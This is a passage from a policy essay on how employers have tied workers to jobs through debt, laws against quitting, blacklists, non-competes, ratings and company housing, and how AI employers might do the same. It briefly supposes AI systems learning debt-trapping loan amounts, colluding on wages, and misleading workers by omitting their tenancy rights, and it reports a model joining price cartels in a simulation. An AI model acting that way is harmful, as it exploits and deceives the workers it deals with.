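The trouble starts when repaying one advance forces a worker to take another. Suppose a worker earns and spends $400 a week, and borrows $100 for a repair at a fee of 5 percent, the rate Scottish ironworks charged for a week's advance. On payday the employer deducts $105, leaving $295 to cover $400 of spending, so the worker borrows again. By cutting $5 from weekly spending, they can hold the debt at $100, but they will pay $260 a year in fees. If they can't cut anything, the debt reaches $265 after 20 weeks.

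The employer could also calculate how much to lend each worker to keep them in debt. At 5 percent interest a week, a worker with $10 a week to spare can never clear a debt of more than $200. For a worker with $30 to spare, the limit is $600. A storekeeper had to guess at these limits, but software with access to wages and spending could calculate them for everyone and offer the first worker $210 and the second $620. As with holding back pay, a system rewarded for higher fees or fewer departures might arrive at such amounts by trial and error.

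Leaving would then be hard even without an exit fee. A worker who owes $220 on the last payday receives $180 of a $400 wage and may wait two weeks or more for a new employer's first payment. The debt was due whether or not the worker left, but the old employer no longer provides the loans that helped the worker get by while repaying it.

An AI employer might also drive out other lenders, as Genicot's landlord does. It can take repayments out of wages before the worker receives them, and it could lend to people who have defaulted elsewhere. The effect would probably be weaker than in the village, since modern lenders can sue borrowers and share credit records. People who already have trouble borrowing would be affected most.

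The Peonage Act would not cover such advances as long as the worker was free to stop working. An AI employer that told indebted workers they would be arrested if they left would be making the kind of threat the court condemned in *Reynolds*. If it threatened to demand immediate payment of a ruinous sum, the nurses' case suggests the forced-labor law could apply. Routine deductions of $105 would probably not violate either law.

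California's law comes closer. It counts consumer loans as debt, and its definition of a worker is probably broad enough to cover contractors. If the AI employer normally recovers its advances from pay, but the contract lets it debit the worker's bank account once the work ends, then leaving triggers the collection, which makes the term illegal. The employer could try to avoid this by making every advance due in seven days, whether or not the worker stays. Quitting would then no longer trigger collection, but a worker who kept borrowing from week to week would be no freer to leave.

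New York's Act would not apply to most of these loans. It does not cover contractors, and an employee who asks for an advance has not agreed to it as a condition of employment. An advance due on the next payday also sets no minimum period of service. The original Act expressly allowed employers to reclaim most sums they had advanced. The amendment deleted that permission, but the new exception for payments that don't depend on job performance may still let employers reclaim much of that money.

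An employer could get money to workers quickly without putting them in debt by paying them each evening, free of charge, for that day's work. An inspector of mines in Scotland proposed something similar, with most wages paid twice a week. With software, the extra paydays would cost almost nothing, so an AI employer would have little excuse for charging for advances instead.

India's Act has the widest reach on paper, because it covers labor that arises from an advance and punishes the lender. A worker would still have to show that the debt took away the freedom to leave. According to Genicot, India's Supreme Court interpreted force broadly in 1982 to include anything that deprives a person of alternatives and compels one course of action. A worker who needed another advance to eat until payday might fit that description, but would have to rely on the same district officials who have rarely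 secured a conviction.

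## Barriers to changing employer

An indebted worker can sometimes clear the loan by moving to a better-paid job. Employers often prevented this by having workers jailed for leaving or by suing whoever hired them next. The economist Suresh Naidu, with various co-authors, has studied such barriers in Britain, the American South and the United Arab Emirates. An AI employer might not need a law to keep workers from leaving, because ratings and shared records could have much the same effect.

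### Jail for leaving early

Until 1875, British workers who quit before the end of a contract committed a crime. Under an 1823 Act, magistrates could send them to prison with hard labor for up to three months, while an employer who broke the same contract owed only money. Employers brought about 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales in the law's last two decades.

In a 2013 paper, Naidu and Noam Yuchtman examined when employers used this law. They looked at districts that produced textiles, iron or coal, whose prices rose and fell at different times. When the price of a district's product rose, employers there wanted more labor and prosecuted more workers. This suggests they used the courts to keep workers whom rivals would have paid more. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose most in the counties that had seen the most prosecutions. Wages also began to follow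 the demand for labor more closely.

Some workers may have gained from the old law. Suppose the going wage is 24 shillings a week in a boom and 16 in a slump, and booms and slumps each last half the time. A cautious worker might accept a steady 19 shillings, a little below the average. But a worker who is free to leave will take the 24 shillings in every boom, and the employer will pay 19 in every slump for labor it could hire at 16. The threat of jail made the steady wage possible. Naidu and Yuchtman think this was part of the bargain. But unions campaigned for years to repeal the law, so many workers evidently didn't want it.

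The finding about prosecutions is less secure than it first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”*, reproduced the original tables, but the results held up in only half of their further checks. The results changed when they made comparisons with prosecutions for other offenses, and when they allowed for events that affected a whole region in a given year. Some of the increase during booms may therefore have occurred because courts were busier in general.

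### Fines for hiring someone else's worker

After the Civil War, Southern planters complained that their neighbors "enticed" workers away with better offers. Once federal troops had withdrawn, state legislatures made it a crime for an employer to do this. A 1905 Arkansas law, as amended in 1923, set a fine of $25 to $500 for luring away or knowingly employing a laborer under contract to someone else. The new employer also became liable for any advances the old employer had made to the worker.

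*Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu, 2010) describes how strictly some courts applied these laws. Dan Ellington left an Alabama farm in March 1885, although his contract ran until August, and William Tarpley hired him at once. Tarpley said he hadn't known about the contract, but the state's supreme court ruled that this was no defense. In Arkansas, a plantation company paid a sharecropper's previous employers for the right to hire him and still lost its case in 1923. John Bridges, a black worker who lived near Wake Forest, quit in a dispute over wages around 1911. His old employer followed him from job to job and threatened to take each new employer to court.

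Such fines also hurt workers who had broken no contract. Suppose a planter guesses that one applicant in five is still under contract elsewhere, and that hiring such an applicant would lead to a conviction half the time. If the fine is $126, each hire adds an expected $12.60 in fines. The planter will make fewer offers, including to the four applicants in five who are free to accept.

Naidu measured the effect using the work histories of 172 black farm workers in Jefferson County, Arkansas. Most sharecroppers had yearly contracts, so the law applied to them more than to casual laborers. He estimated that doubling the maximum fine from its average of $126 reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 percent to 12 percent. The abstract gives a much larger effect that is hard to reconcile with these figures: a 12 percent drop in moves for a 10 percent increase in the fine.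 Arkansas changed its fine only twice in the period, so the estimate is based on little variation in the fine.

The effect on wages was small. Across the Southern states, a 10 percent increase in the fine lowered daily farm wages by about 0.1 percent, so doubling the fine would have lowered wages by roughly 1 percent. But these were mostly casual laborers' wages, and sharecroppers probably lost more. Pay also rose less with experience for Black farm workers who had spent their careers under high fines, perhaps because they had received fewer job offers.

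These laws were easier to enforce than the early Truck Acts because they did not rely on workers to sue. A planter who lost a sharecropper to another planter could take legal action against that planter, who had the money to pay. Naidu argues that courts were therefore more likely to apply these laws as written than laws aimed directly at black workers.

### The end of the no-objection certificate

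In the United Arab Emirates, where migrants make up 96 percent of the workforce, visas tied workers to their employers. Before 2011, a migrant whose contract had expired needed a "no-objection certificate" from the old employer to work for a new one. Without it, the worker had to renew the contract or leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged workers substantial fees for the certificate. In January 2011 the government dropped the requirement for workers whose contracts had expired, but kept it for those who wanted to leave mid-contract.

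Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2014), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, tracked pay and employment in the months before and after each worker's contract ended. They had payroll records for about 427,000 workers, who typically earned around $300 a month. Their method relied on the timing of contracts. Standard contracts lasted three years, so whether one ended just before or just after the reform depended on when the worker had signed it, in 2007 or 2008, long before anyone expected a change.

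By the central estimate, pay after expiry rose about 11 percent more for workers whose contracts ended after the reform than for those whose contracts ended before it. The estimate falls to about 5 percent when it is adjusted for differences in earlier earnings. It ranges from 3 to 18 percent under extreme assumptions about what workers who left the country would have earned had they stayed.

Very few workers had to change employers to get this raise, because an employer that knows its workers can go elsewhere will pay more to keep them. The reform roughly doubled the chance that a worker changed employers when a contract ended, but the increase was only about 2 percentage points. Workers became more likely to stay with their old firm, because far fewer left the country. If the reform had just pushed up wages in a competitive market, firms would have kept fewer of these workers, so the rise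 in both pay and retention is good evidence of monopsony. By the study's estimate, workers received about half of what they added to output before the reform and up to 60 percent afterward.

### What happened to new migrants

The same reform seems to have hurt migrants who had not yet arrived. Firms with many contracts expiring after the reform hired about 2 to 4 percent fewer new migrants than they otherwise would have, and paid them about 3 percent less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on existing workers, and the drop in pay is not statistically significant in some narrower samples. But it fits the researchers' model, in which a firm that can keep more of its experienced workers needs fewer recruits and has less reason to pay them well. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), reaches the same conclusion.

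For newcomers who still got a job, the loss may have been temporary. A 3 percent cut to a $300 monthly wage is $9 a month, or $216 over a two-year contract. If they get the 11 percent raise when that contract ends, worth $33 a month, they make up the loss in about seven months. People who were never hired never get that raise. If a job in the Emirates would have raised someone's earnings by $200 a month, missing out on it cancels out the raises of six existing workers.

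A study, union or court that heard only from existing workers would have missed this harm to newcomers. Shing-Yi Wang, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the findings show a trade-off between openness to new immigrants and the treatment of those already in the country. The harm to newcomers appears small and uncertain, so it isn't a good reason to keep workers tied to an employer. But any remedy for lock-in could make employers less willing to hire beginners, and an evaluation should check for that effect.

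The United States, like the Gulf states, has tied visas. Its H-2B visa ties seasonal workers to a particular employer. An AI agent without legal identity presumably couldn't sponsor a visa, but a company could sponsor workers and let an AI manage them. If the AI dismissed someone, that person might also have to leave the country, and an AI as forgetful as Luna would be poor at deciding whom to dismiss.

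### Blacklists

An employer can also keep a worker out of other jobs by sharing the worker's name with other employers. In 2009, Britain's data protection regulator seized the files of the Consulting Association, a private agency that kept records on more than 3,000 construction workers. Over 40 building companies had paid to check applicants against these files, many of which recorded union activity or complaints about safety. Workers who had been turned down for years could not prove why until the regulator found the files.

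Britain banned this kind of blacklist in 2010, making it illegal to compile, sell or use lists of union members and activists in order to discriminate against them. American federal law forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of union activity. Many states passed their own laws against blacklisting, some in the nineteenth century, but these are often narrow. California, for example, makes it a crime to use a false statement to stop a former employee from getting work, but the rule doesn't cover true statements, such as that the worker once led a strike.

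### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. Unlike a stay-or-pay clause, which bills the worker for leaving, it leaves them with worse jobs to move to. Suppose a hairdresser earns $20 an hour and could earn the same at another salon, but only $16 outside the trade. A one-year ban would cost the hairdresser $4 an hour for 2,000 hours, or $8,000. By the earlier formula, the salon could pay as little as $18 an hour to a hairdresser who expected to work 4,000 hours in whichever job they chose.

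An employer may have a fair reason to use a noncompete clause for an engineer who knows its plans, but that reason is much weaker for a hairdresser or a sandwich maker, who has few secrets to take to a competitor.

The United States has no general federal ban on non-competes. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have prohibited most of them, but district courts found that it exceeded the agency's authority and was arbitrary, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The agency dropped its appeals on September 5, 2025, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions* reports. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (2026) removed the rule from the federal code. The agency can still challenge individual employers' agreements, but this helps only the workers at those companies.

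Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. The Workforce Mobility Act would limit non-competes except in certain cases, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026). McGreevy's *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul* (2026) describes the other bill, which would ban non-competes for employees who earn under $100,000 a year. (This Luna is Representative Anna Paulina Luna, not the AI shop manager.) An income limit like this would protect the hairdresser but would not void the engineer's non-compete.

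For now, protection varies by state. California has long refused to enforce almost all non-competes. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a wave of laws in other states, passed since the federal rule failed, that limit non-competes for healthcare workers. Littler's *New Year, New Employment Laws* reports that more state limits on employment agreements take effect on January 1, 2027.

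Penalties for noncompete clauses matter as much as the ban on them. If a law only makes the clause void, an employer loses nothing by including it, and a worker who doesn't know the law may obey the clause anyway. Colorado punishes employers for unlawful noncompete clauses. Littler's *Colorado Extends Noncompete Penalties to Older Agreements* reports that on November 5, 2026, the state's court of appeals extended those penalties to agreements signed before the penalties existed.

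An AI employer could add a non-compete to every contract for a ten-dollar errand, forbidding the worker to take tasks from rival agents for a month. A law that protects only employees might not help these contractors. But a worker who may not serve other clients looks much more like an employee, and a court might decide that the company behind the agent owes the minimum wage.

### Ratings that stay behind

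Clients and AI agents on a task platform use workers' ratings to decide whom to hire, and workers who move to another platform start again without any. Suppose someone earns $20 an hour and would earn $15 on the new platform for the first 400 hours, until they had enough good ratings. Moving would cost them $2,000 in lost earnings, as much as the exit fee in the earlier examples. But nobody has charged a fee, so California's and New York's laws on stay-or-pay clauses don't apply.

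A rating that workers can't take to another platform resembles wages already earned, since it comes from work they have finished and they lose it along with the job. The platform also has some claim to the rating, because it collected the reviews and removed the fake ones. A rival may have good reason not to trust the platform's scores.

Data-portability rights cover part of a worker's record. The European Union's general data protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have "provided" to a company. Regulators read this to include records of what someone did on a service, but not conclusions the company drew from them. A worker could therefore take a log of finished tasks, but perhaps not the score based on it. The EU directive on platform work expressly adds ratings and reviews, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national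 law. It applies only to digital labor platforms, so it probably would not cover a single shop with an AI manager. California gives workers at larger companies a right to a copy of their data, but has no equivalent rule making ratings useful elsewhere.

A copy of a worker's record has little value if the next employer can't read it or suspects a forgery. An effective law would require platforms to issue records in a common format, with a digital signature that anyone could check. The law couldn't easily force a new employer to consider the ratings, but AI agents that choose among thousands of strangers would probably use them.

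Portable ratings could also hurt people with bad ratings, because applicants who are free to withhold their ratings may in effect have to show them. Suppose four applicants have ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and can choose whether to show them. The applicant with the 5 shows it. The employer then assumes that the others average 3, so the applicant with the 4 shows it too. The applicant with the 3 does the same to avoid being taken for a 2.5, and the employer can work out the last rating without seeing it.

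Nineteenth-century French law required workers to carry a booklet, the *livret*, in which employers recorded when they came and left and what they still owed. A portability law could prevent a modern version by making workers' scores expire after a year while letting them keep proof of their past work. Applicants with the lowest scores could then start again without losing credit for years of experience.

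The Emirates' reform also suggests that letting workers keep their ratings when they leave a platform could hurt beginners. A platform that gives beginners their first tasks accepts some bad work because it hopes to keep the workers who turn out to be good. If those workers can leave with their ratings, the platform may offer beginners fewer tasks or lower pay. The effect may be small, as it seems to have been for new migrants, but it would most likely show up in beginners' pay.

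### Closed accounts and second jobs

A platform can close a worker's account in seconds. This is a dismissal, and it also makes the next job harder to get if the worker's ratings disappear with the account. A right to download the ratings doesn't help a worker who can no longer log in, so platforms would have to keep the records available for some time after closing the account. They would also have to give a reason for the closure that the worker could contest.

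The threat of deactivation can also stop workers from keeping a second source of income, such as the Lyft work that weakened Uber's hold on its drivers. Suppose a platform offers its best tasks only to people who are available 35 hours a week. To qualify, a worker who splits 40 hours between two platforms must give up most of the work on the other one, and their ratings there go out of date. Software could thus penalize workers for their independence, much as the Carnbroe storekeeper did, even if the platform doesn't forbid work elsewhere and no one planned the penalty.

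A ban on exclusivity clauses would not stop a platform from favoring workers who have no other job when it assigns tasks, because an employer can reasonably want workers to be available. A law would have to prohibit platforms from using information about a worker's other jobs to assign tasks, and let an inspector test whether they do.

### Scores shared between agents

AI agents could share workers' scores as easily as they share any other data. Much of this sharing would be useful. An agent hiring someone to collect a parcel could check whether that person has stolen parcels before, and reliable workers would get jobs faster.

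If employers rely on one shared score, a single mistake can lead all of them to reject a good worker. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. Five employers judging independently would all reject only one good applicant in 100,000, but five using the same score would all reject one in ten. John Bridges's old employer had to find out where he was working and threaten each new employer separately, whereas a new employer would already have a bad score when the worker applied.

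Blacklisting laws would apply to few of these scores. The British regulations cover union membership and activity, not a general rating for "reliability", even if the rating fell because the worker complained about pay. A worker might show that the score was a disguised record of union activity, but would first have to learn how the system calculated it. California's law applies only to false statements, and it is hard to prove that a score of 2 out of 5 is false.

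The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background checks, is more promising. A company that compiles reports on workers for employers must let the workers see and dispute the contents, and an employer must show an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. But the Act exempts a company that shares only its own experience with a worker. If one agent directly tells another how a worker performed, the exemption may apply, although the effect on the worker is the same.

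To close that gap, the law would have to give workers a copy of any score that passes between employers, whatever its source, along with the reasons for it and a way to correct it. Two agents that run on the same model may still reject the same application for the same bad reason without sharing a score or a list. Neither this requirement nor a law against lists would cover that case. Regulators would have to test the model on sample applications, or require employers to have a person review some of its rejections.

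### Recruiters that don't bid against each other

American antitrust law already forbids employers from agreeing not to recruit each other's workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements, and the companies settled. Four of them later paid $415 million to end a lawsuit by their employees. Unlike most of the laws discussed so far, antitrust law protects competition for contractors' work as well as employees'.

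If two AI recruiters exchanged messages and agreed to cap pay, the same law should apply to the companies behind them. This concern is realistic because Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels in its simulated business, and a wage cartel works the same way. The messages would at least provide evidence if the companies had to keep them.

But employers can avoid a bidding war without any agreement between them. Suppose two employers each have 50 workers who add $25 an hour and earn $18, so each employer makes $350 an hour. If one raises pay to $18.50, it attracts all 100 workers and makes $650 an hour until the other matches the raise, when each goes back to 50 workers and makes $325. Over 1,000 hours, the first employer makes more money by raising pay only if its rival takes more than about 77 hours to respond. A rival that reviews pay once a year would respond far too late to make the raise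 unprofitable. Software that checks rivals' job listings every hour would match the raise almost at once, so neither employer has a reason to offer it.

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two recruiting systems that each learn the same behavior independently have not made one. An antitrust case is more likely to succeed when both employers buy their recruiting system from the same supplier. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using private data from their competitors. A system that set wages using rival employers' private payroll data could face a similar complaint.

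In the example, a rule that let employers change their advertised pay only once a month would help, because the first employer to raise pay would keep its advantage for about 160 working hours, long enough to make the raise worthwhile. The rule would also delay raises that employers wanted to give for other reasons, so it would make most sense where a few automated recruiters did most of the hiring. A rule against using rivals' private pay data would not help in the example, because job listings are public.

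## Homes and towns owned by the employer

Even a comfortable company house at a fair rent can keep a worker from taking a better offer if the right to live there ends with the job.

Suppose a move costs $700 for a van and unpaid days off. A family that must be out within a week may also need two weeks in a motel at $90 a night and $40 of storage, for a total of $2,000. Spread over 1,000 hours of work, that lets the employer pay $2 an hour less than a rival. If the same family, in the same house at the same rent, has two months to find a new place, the move costs only $700, and the employer can pay only 70 cents an hour less.

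Owning workers' homes gives an employer even more power in a strike. Strikers want to keep their jobs, but the employer can evict them as if they had quit, then offer the houses to replacements.

An employer that owns the whole town also controls its streets, shops and meeting halls. The Social Welfare History Project's *Company Towns 1890s to 1935* describes companies that housed workers behind fences or guards, supposedly to protect them from dishonest traveling salesmen. The guards could also turn away a union organizer, or a peddler who undercut the company store.

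### Wages and rents at Pullman

In 1880 the Pullman company, which made railroad sleeping cars, began building a town beside its new factory south of Chicago. It put up 2,200 houses and tenements and rented them to its employees. It also owned the streets, a church, the school buildings, a theater, a hotel and the gasworks. Independent storekeepers rented the shops, and the company said it took no share of their profits.

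Pullman did not pay in scrip, although many people believe it did. The National Park Service's *Fact or Fiction* found no evidence of scrip and cites an 1882 newspaper report of cash wages between $1.25 and $3 a day. At first the company deducted rent from tenants' pay. When an Illinois law put this practice in doubt, the company gave each tenant two checks, one for exactly the rent and one for the remainder, and expected the tenant to hand back the rent check at the company's bank. Tenants could in theory have spent the rent check on something else, but they would have been withholding rent from their own employer.

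After the financial panic of 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged. Seamstresses who had earned $39.85 a month were earning $22.14 by April 1894, a fall of 44 percent. A seamstress who paid $10 a month for housing would have had $12.14 left after rent, down 59 percent from $29.85. Jennie Curtis, a seamstress, told a union convention that when her father died owing the company about $60 in rent, it made her pay the debt from her wages.

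George Pullman, the company's founder, argued that renting houses and building cars were separate businesses, so lower wages were no reason to lower rents. He also pointed out that the houses earned less than 4 percent a year. An independent landlord might have said the same, but its tenants could have looked for a cheaper home without worrying about their jobs. Many Pullman workers, however, believed that the company laid off its tenants last when orders were short. The federal commission that investigated the dispute found that Pullman's rents were 20 to 25 percent higher than those for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns, though the company's town was cleaner and had better parks.

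The workers asked the company to restore their wages or reduce their rents. It refused, and they went on strike in May 1894. Members of the American Railway Union then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, which disrupted rail traffic across much of the country until a federal court order and federal troops broke the boycott in July. The company apparently evicted no one during the strike, even though its tenants owed a great deal of rent and its leases allowed it to end a tenancy on ten days' notice.

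### A company with no power to own a town

After the strike, the attorney general of Illinois sued to make the company show what right it had to own a town. He lost in the lower court, but in October 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, with three judges dissenting.

The case depended on the company's charter, the 1867 law that created it. The charter allowed it to make and sell railroad cars and to own land necessary for that business. The company argued that the houses were necessary because skilled workers would not come without somewhere to live, and when it bought the site, there were at most 25 homes within two miles, all occupied.

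The court agreed that workers needed homes but rejected the claim that the company had to provide them. Chicago was a few miles away by rail, so private builders and shopkeepers would have come if the company had left them room. The judges contrasted Pullman with mines and sawmills in remote places, where other courts had allowed companies to house their workers. They also called company ownership of a whole town "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions".

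The company kept its factory and could still rent out spare rooms in its Chicago office building and sell surplus steam to a neighbor. But it had to give up the town, and over roughly the next decade it sold the houses, many of them to their tenants.

An attorney general could not easily repeat this argument today. American states now generally let a corporation pursue any lawful business, so a company that runs an AI employer could also own apartments without exceeding its powers. Forbidding this would require a new law.

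### Evictions in the coal camps

A large share of American coal miners and their families were living in houses that belonged to their employers in the early 1920s, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Marsh v. Alabama*. Many of their leases ended automatically with the job, or gave the family only a few days to leave. Some also let the company keep out visitors it disapproved of. Courts in West Virginia often treated a miner in a company house as a servant lodging with his master, so he did not get the notice an ordinary tenant would. The three days Fred Mooney's family had to leave town were therefore not unusual.

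Evictions could turn violent. In May 1920, private detectives evicted the families of union miners from houses owned by the Stone Mountain Coal Company near Matewan, West Virginia. The local police chief, Sid Hatfield, challenged their authority, and in the gunfight that followed seven detectives, two miners and the mayor died. Matewan was an independent town with its own police, but in many company towns the company paid the deputy responsible for protecting the tenants.

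Families evicted during the region's strikes often lived for months in tents on land that the companies did not control. A miner who quit alone could usually find a vacant house in another camp, but there were not enough for a few hundred families evicted in the same week.

### The case for company housing

The economic historian Price Fishback found fairly ordinary prices at company stores, and his *The economics of company housing* (1992) reached a similar conclusion about rents. According to Boyd's summary, companies charged about the same rents as landlords in independent towns, and paid about 3.4 percent lower wages where they provided exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets. Miners therefore seem to have paid for better housing through lower wages. Bet On It's *Unfettered* adds that companies earned about as much on houses as on other investments, and that their rents were similar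 to or lower than those in many cities.

Fishback argues that company housing protected isolated mines from high rents charged by outside landlords. A mine could not open without homes, and an outside builder who owned the only houses could have charged high rents. Suppose a house costs $6 a month to provide, and miners will come only if they have $50 a month left after rent. A mine that rents out its own houses at cost must pay each miner $56 a month. If an independent landlord charges $10, the mine must pay $60. The miner has $50 left either way, and the extra $4 goes from the mine to the landlord.

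In this example, company housing mainly protects the mine. Miners benefit if cheaper labor lets the mine hire more of them, or if they would otherwise have paid part of the higher rent. The example also assumes that miners compare offers before they move. Once a family has settled in, the mine could raise the rent by more than the landlord would have, until moving away became worthwhile. Fishback's evidence suggests that companies did not usually do this, perhaps because miners moved often and wrote home about bad camps.

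The economist Alex Tabarrok goes further in Marginal Revolution's *In Defense of the Company Town* (2015) and argues that renting made it easier for miners to leave. A miner who buys a house for $700 in a town with one mine may get only $200 for it when the mine closes, while a tenant can leave without that loss. In a critical reply, the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money accepts that building a company town in an isolated place could make sense.

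Tabarrok's point holds for quitting but not for strikes. The owner of that $700 house would have had trouble moving away, but the mine could not have evicted the family for joining a union. Fishback's findings on rent don't settle this either, since a company can charge a normal rent and still evict strikers. There is good evidence that coal companies were not unusually greedy landlords, but their power over workers came largely from the terms on which a tenancy ended.

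### Selling the houses or protecting the tenants

Selling company houses to residents worked fairly well at Pullman, where a homeowner could take a job elsewhere in Chicago. In a remote coal camp, buying a house protected a family from eviction but could leave them with a house they could not resell, so buyers there needed a low price or a promise that the company would buy the house back.

Tenancy law can protect workers even while their employer owns their homes. In most American states, a landlord must give notice and get a court order before removing a tenant. The protection is often weaker for people who live on site as part of their work, such as farmworkers and building superintendents. Courts may treat the home as part of their pay, so that their right to it ends with the job. California's ban on stay-or-pay clauses probably would not help them, because losing a home is not a debt.

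The law can also stop an employer from isolating the workers it houses. In 1970 a New Jersey farmer refused to let a lawyer and a health worker meet privately with migrant workers living on his land, one of whom needed medical care. The visitors stayed, and a court convicted them of trespassing. The state's supreme court overturned the convictions in *State v. Shack* (1971), ruling that owning the land did not give the farmer the right to cut workers off from such help.

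### Free speech on a company's sidewalk

The best-known American ruling on company towns came from Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, owned by the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on a sidewalk there without the company's permission. When she refused to leave, a deputy sheriff paid by the company to police the town arrested her for trespassing.

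In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned her conviction. The Constitution's guarantee of free speech normally restricts only the government, but the Court noted that, apart from being owned by a company, Chickasaw had "all the characteristics of any other American town". The majority reasoned that its residents needed information as much as people elsewhere, and that Alabama could not use its criminal law to let a company decide what they heard.

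After the ruling, Gulf Shipbuilding could no longer have Marsh arrested for handing out leaflets, but residents gained no new protection if the company wanted to dismiss and evict them.

In 1968 the court extended *Marsh* to people picketing at a shopping mall, because the mall's walkways served the same purpose as public sidewalks. It rejected that reasoning four years later, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hudgens v. National Labor Relations Board*. In *Hudgens*, decided in 1976, striking warehouse workers had picketed their employer's shop inside a mall. The court held that they had no constitutional right to be there, since a mall was not a town, and that they could rely only on labor law. States can protect more speech than this, and California's constitution protects some speech in privately owned malls.

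Online platforms resemble Chickasaw even less. Prager University, a conservative media organization, sued Google after YouTube restricted access to some of its videos. In *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that YouTube was a private forum, however many people used it. According to a passage quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *YouTube Isn’t a State Actor (DUH)*, YouTube just runs a platform for videos and does not perform "all the necessary municipal functions".

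An AI employer could therefore block messages about pay on its work app without violating *Marsh*, though labor law might forbid the blocking. If the company behind the AI also owned the streets and sidewalks where its workers lived and ran the other services of a town, *Marsh* would protect someone handing out leaflets there. Most AI employers would never own enough to meet that test.

### Starbase, Texas

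SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has built a company town around its launch site on the Texas coast, about 20 miles from Brownsville. In May 2025, residents voted 212 to 6 to make it a city. More than three in five eligible voters worked for SpaceX, and the company said it owned all but 10 of the properties, according to KERA News' *This election will decide if Elon Musk gets his own city* (2025).

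SpaceX's job advertisement *Facilities Supervisor (Starbase Village)* describes nearly 1,000 "bed units", a private school, restaurants and bars. SpaceX has also set up a clinic. The workforce numbers about 4,000, so most workers must live elsewhere. Planning Magazine's *SpaceX Gets a Crash Course in Launching a Company Town* reports the company's estimate that 70 percent of the workforce is local. Workers who can commute from Brownsville have a choice of housing that families in an isolated coal camp lacked.

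Unlike Pullman or Chickasaw, Starbase has a public government. It must hold open meetings, and the Constitution's free-speech guarantee applies to it directly. The city is hiring its own police force of six officers and two sergeants (Putman, 2026, *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department*). By September 2026 it was also looking for a part-time judge and a prosecutor (Koithan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*).

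But two of the city's three commissioners work for SpaceX, including the mayor, who is a vice president there. At a hearing on December 9, 2026, the three will consider SpaceX's request for a property tax break on a planned $24 billion data center and power plant, according to *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026). In its first week, the city asked SpaceX for an interest-free loan of $1.55 million, which it planned to repay from property taxes, including SpaceX's. A former city manager elsewhere in South Texas told the Texas Tribune that the arrangement was legal but kind of like "a shell game" (*Starbase, Texas' newest city, has liftoff*, 2025).

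The city also has power over the few property owners other than the company. In 2025 some residents were notified of a hearing on whether they could keep using their property as they had. The commission later passed its zoning plan unanimously, over the objections of several landowners. City administrator Kent Myers complains that people often confuse the city with the company.

The gates make their confusion understandable. According to the City of Starbase's *Gate access* page, contractors should ask their contact at SpaceX, and residents who don't work for the company get access when someone adds them to a lease. Opening a help ticket requires access to SpaceX's network. A dismissed employee who lost network access before moving out might have trouble getting a moving van through the gate.

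How hard it is for Starbase workers to leave the company depends mostly on how long they can stay in their homes afterward. If the lease ended with the job, a dismissed worker who moved out of the city would also lose the right to vote there. By controlling housing, the company could then influence who gets to vote for the commissioners, even with a secret ballot and no pressure on anyone's vote.

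### One system in every role

An AI employer could combine these roles without building a town. It could rent apartments and sublet them to workers, lend them money before payday, run the shuttle to work, and answer their questions about law and money. Each service might be cheap and useful. The danger is that when the employer ends a worker's job, it could also end all these services within seconds.

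Suppose a dismissed worker is due $900 in final pay and owes $220 on an advance. The system deducts the advance, cancels the worker's shuttle pass and gives the worker a week to leave the apartment. The worker has $680 for a move that costs $2,000, and no ride to job interviews. If unconnected companies had provided these services, the worker would still owe the $220 but could still ride the shuttle, and the landlord would have no reason to evict a tenant who could pay the next month's rent.

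Even without a dismissal, bad advice could keep a worker from leaving. Someone who earns $18 an hour might ask the system whether to take a $20 job expected to last 1,000 hours. The new job would pay $2,000 more in total, so the worker would gain nothing if moving cost $2,000. If the law gives tenants two months to move out, the moving cost falls to $700 and the worker would gain $1,300. The system could keep the worker simply by failing to mention the notice period.

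The law could prevent the worst of this by requiring the employer to continue the other services after the job ends. A former employee could keep the apartment at the same rent for two months, keep using the shuttle at the ordinary fare, and repay any advance on the original schedule. If workers stay for 20 months on average and then keep their rooms for another two, the employer needs 10 percent more rooms. That may be expensive at a remote site, but it would cost less than leaving the site without housing.

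Near a city, a legislature could go further and forbid large employers to be landlords to their own workers. This would restore by statute the limit that the Pullman ruling based on the company's charter. The law would also have to cover companies connected to the employer. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods that they produced or owned, partly to keep them out of coal mining, but in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned.

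AI makes separate ownership even less useful, because an employer and an unrelated landlord could both use the same system to make their decisions. A separation law would also have to restrict the flow of information. The system that manages the apartments should not receive data on who is about to lose a job, and the one that sets wages should not receive data on who is behind on rent. Inspectors could check this from records of which data each system used, although that would be harder than looking up who owns a building.

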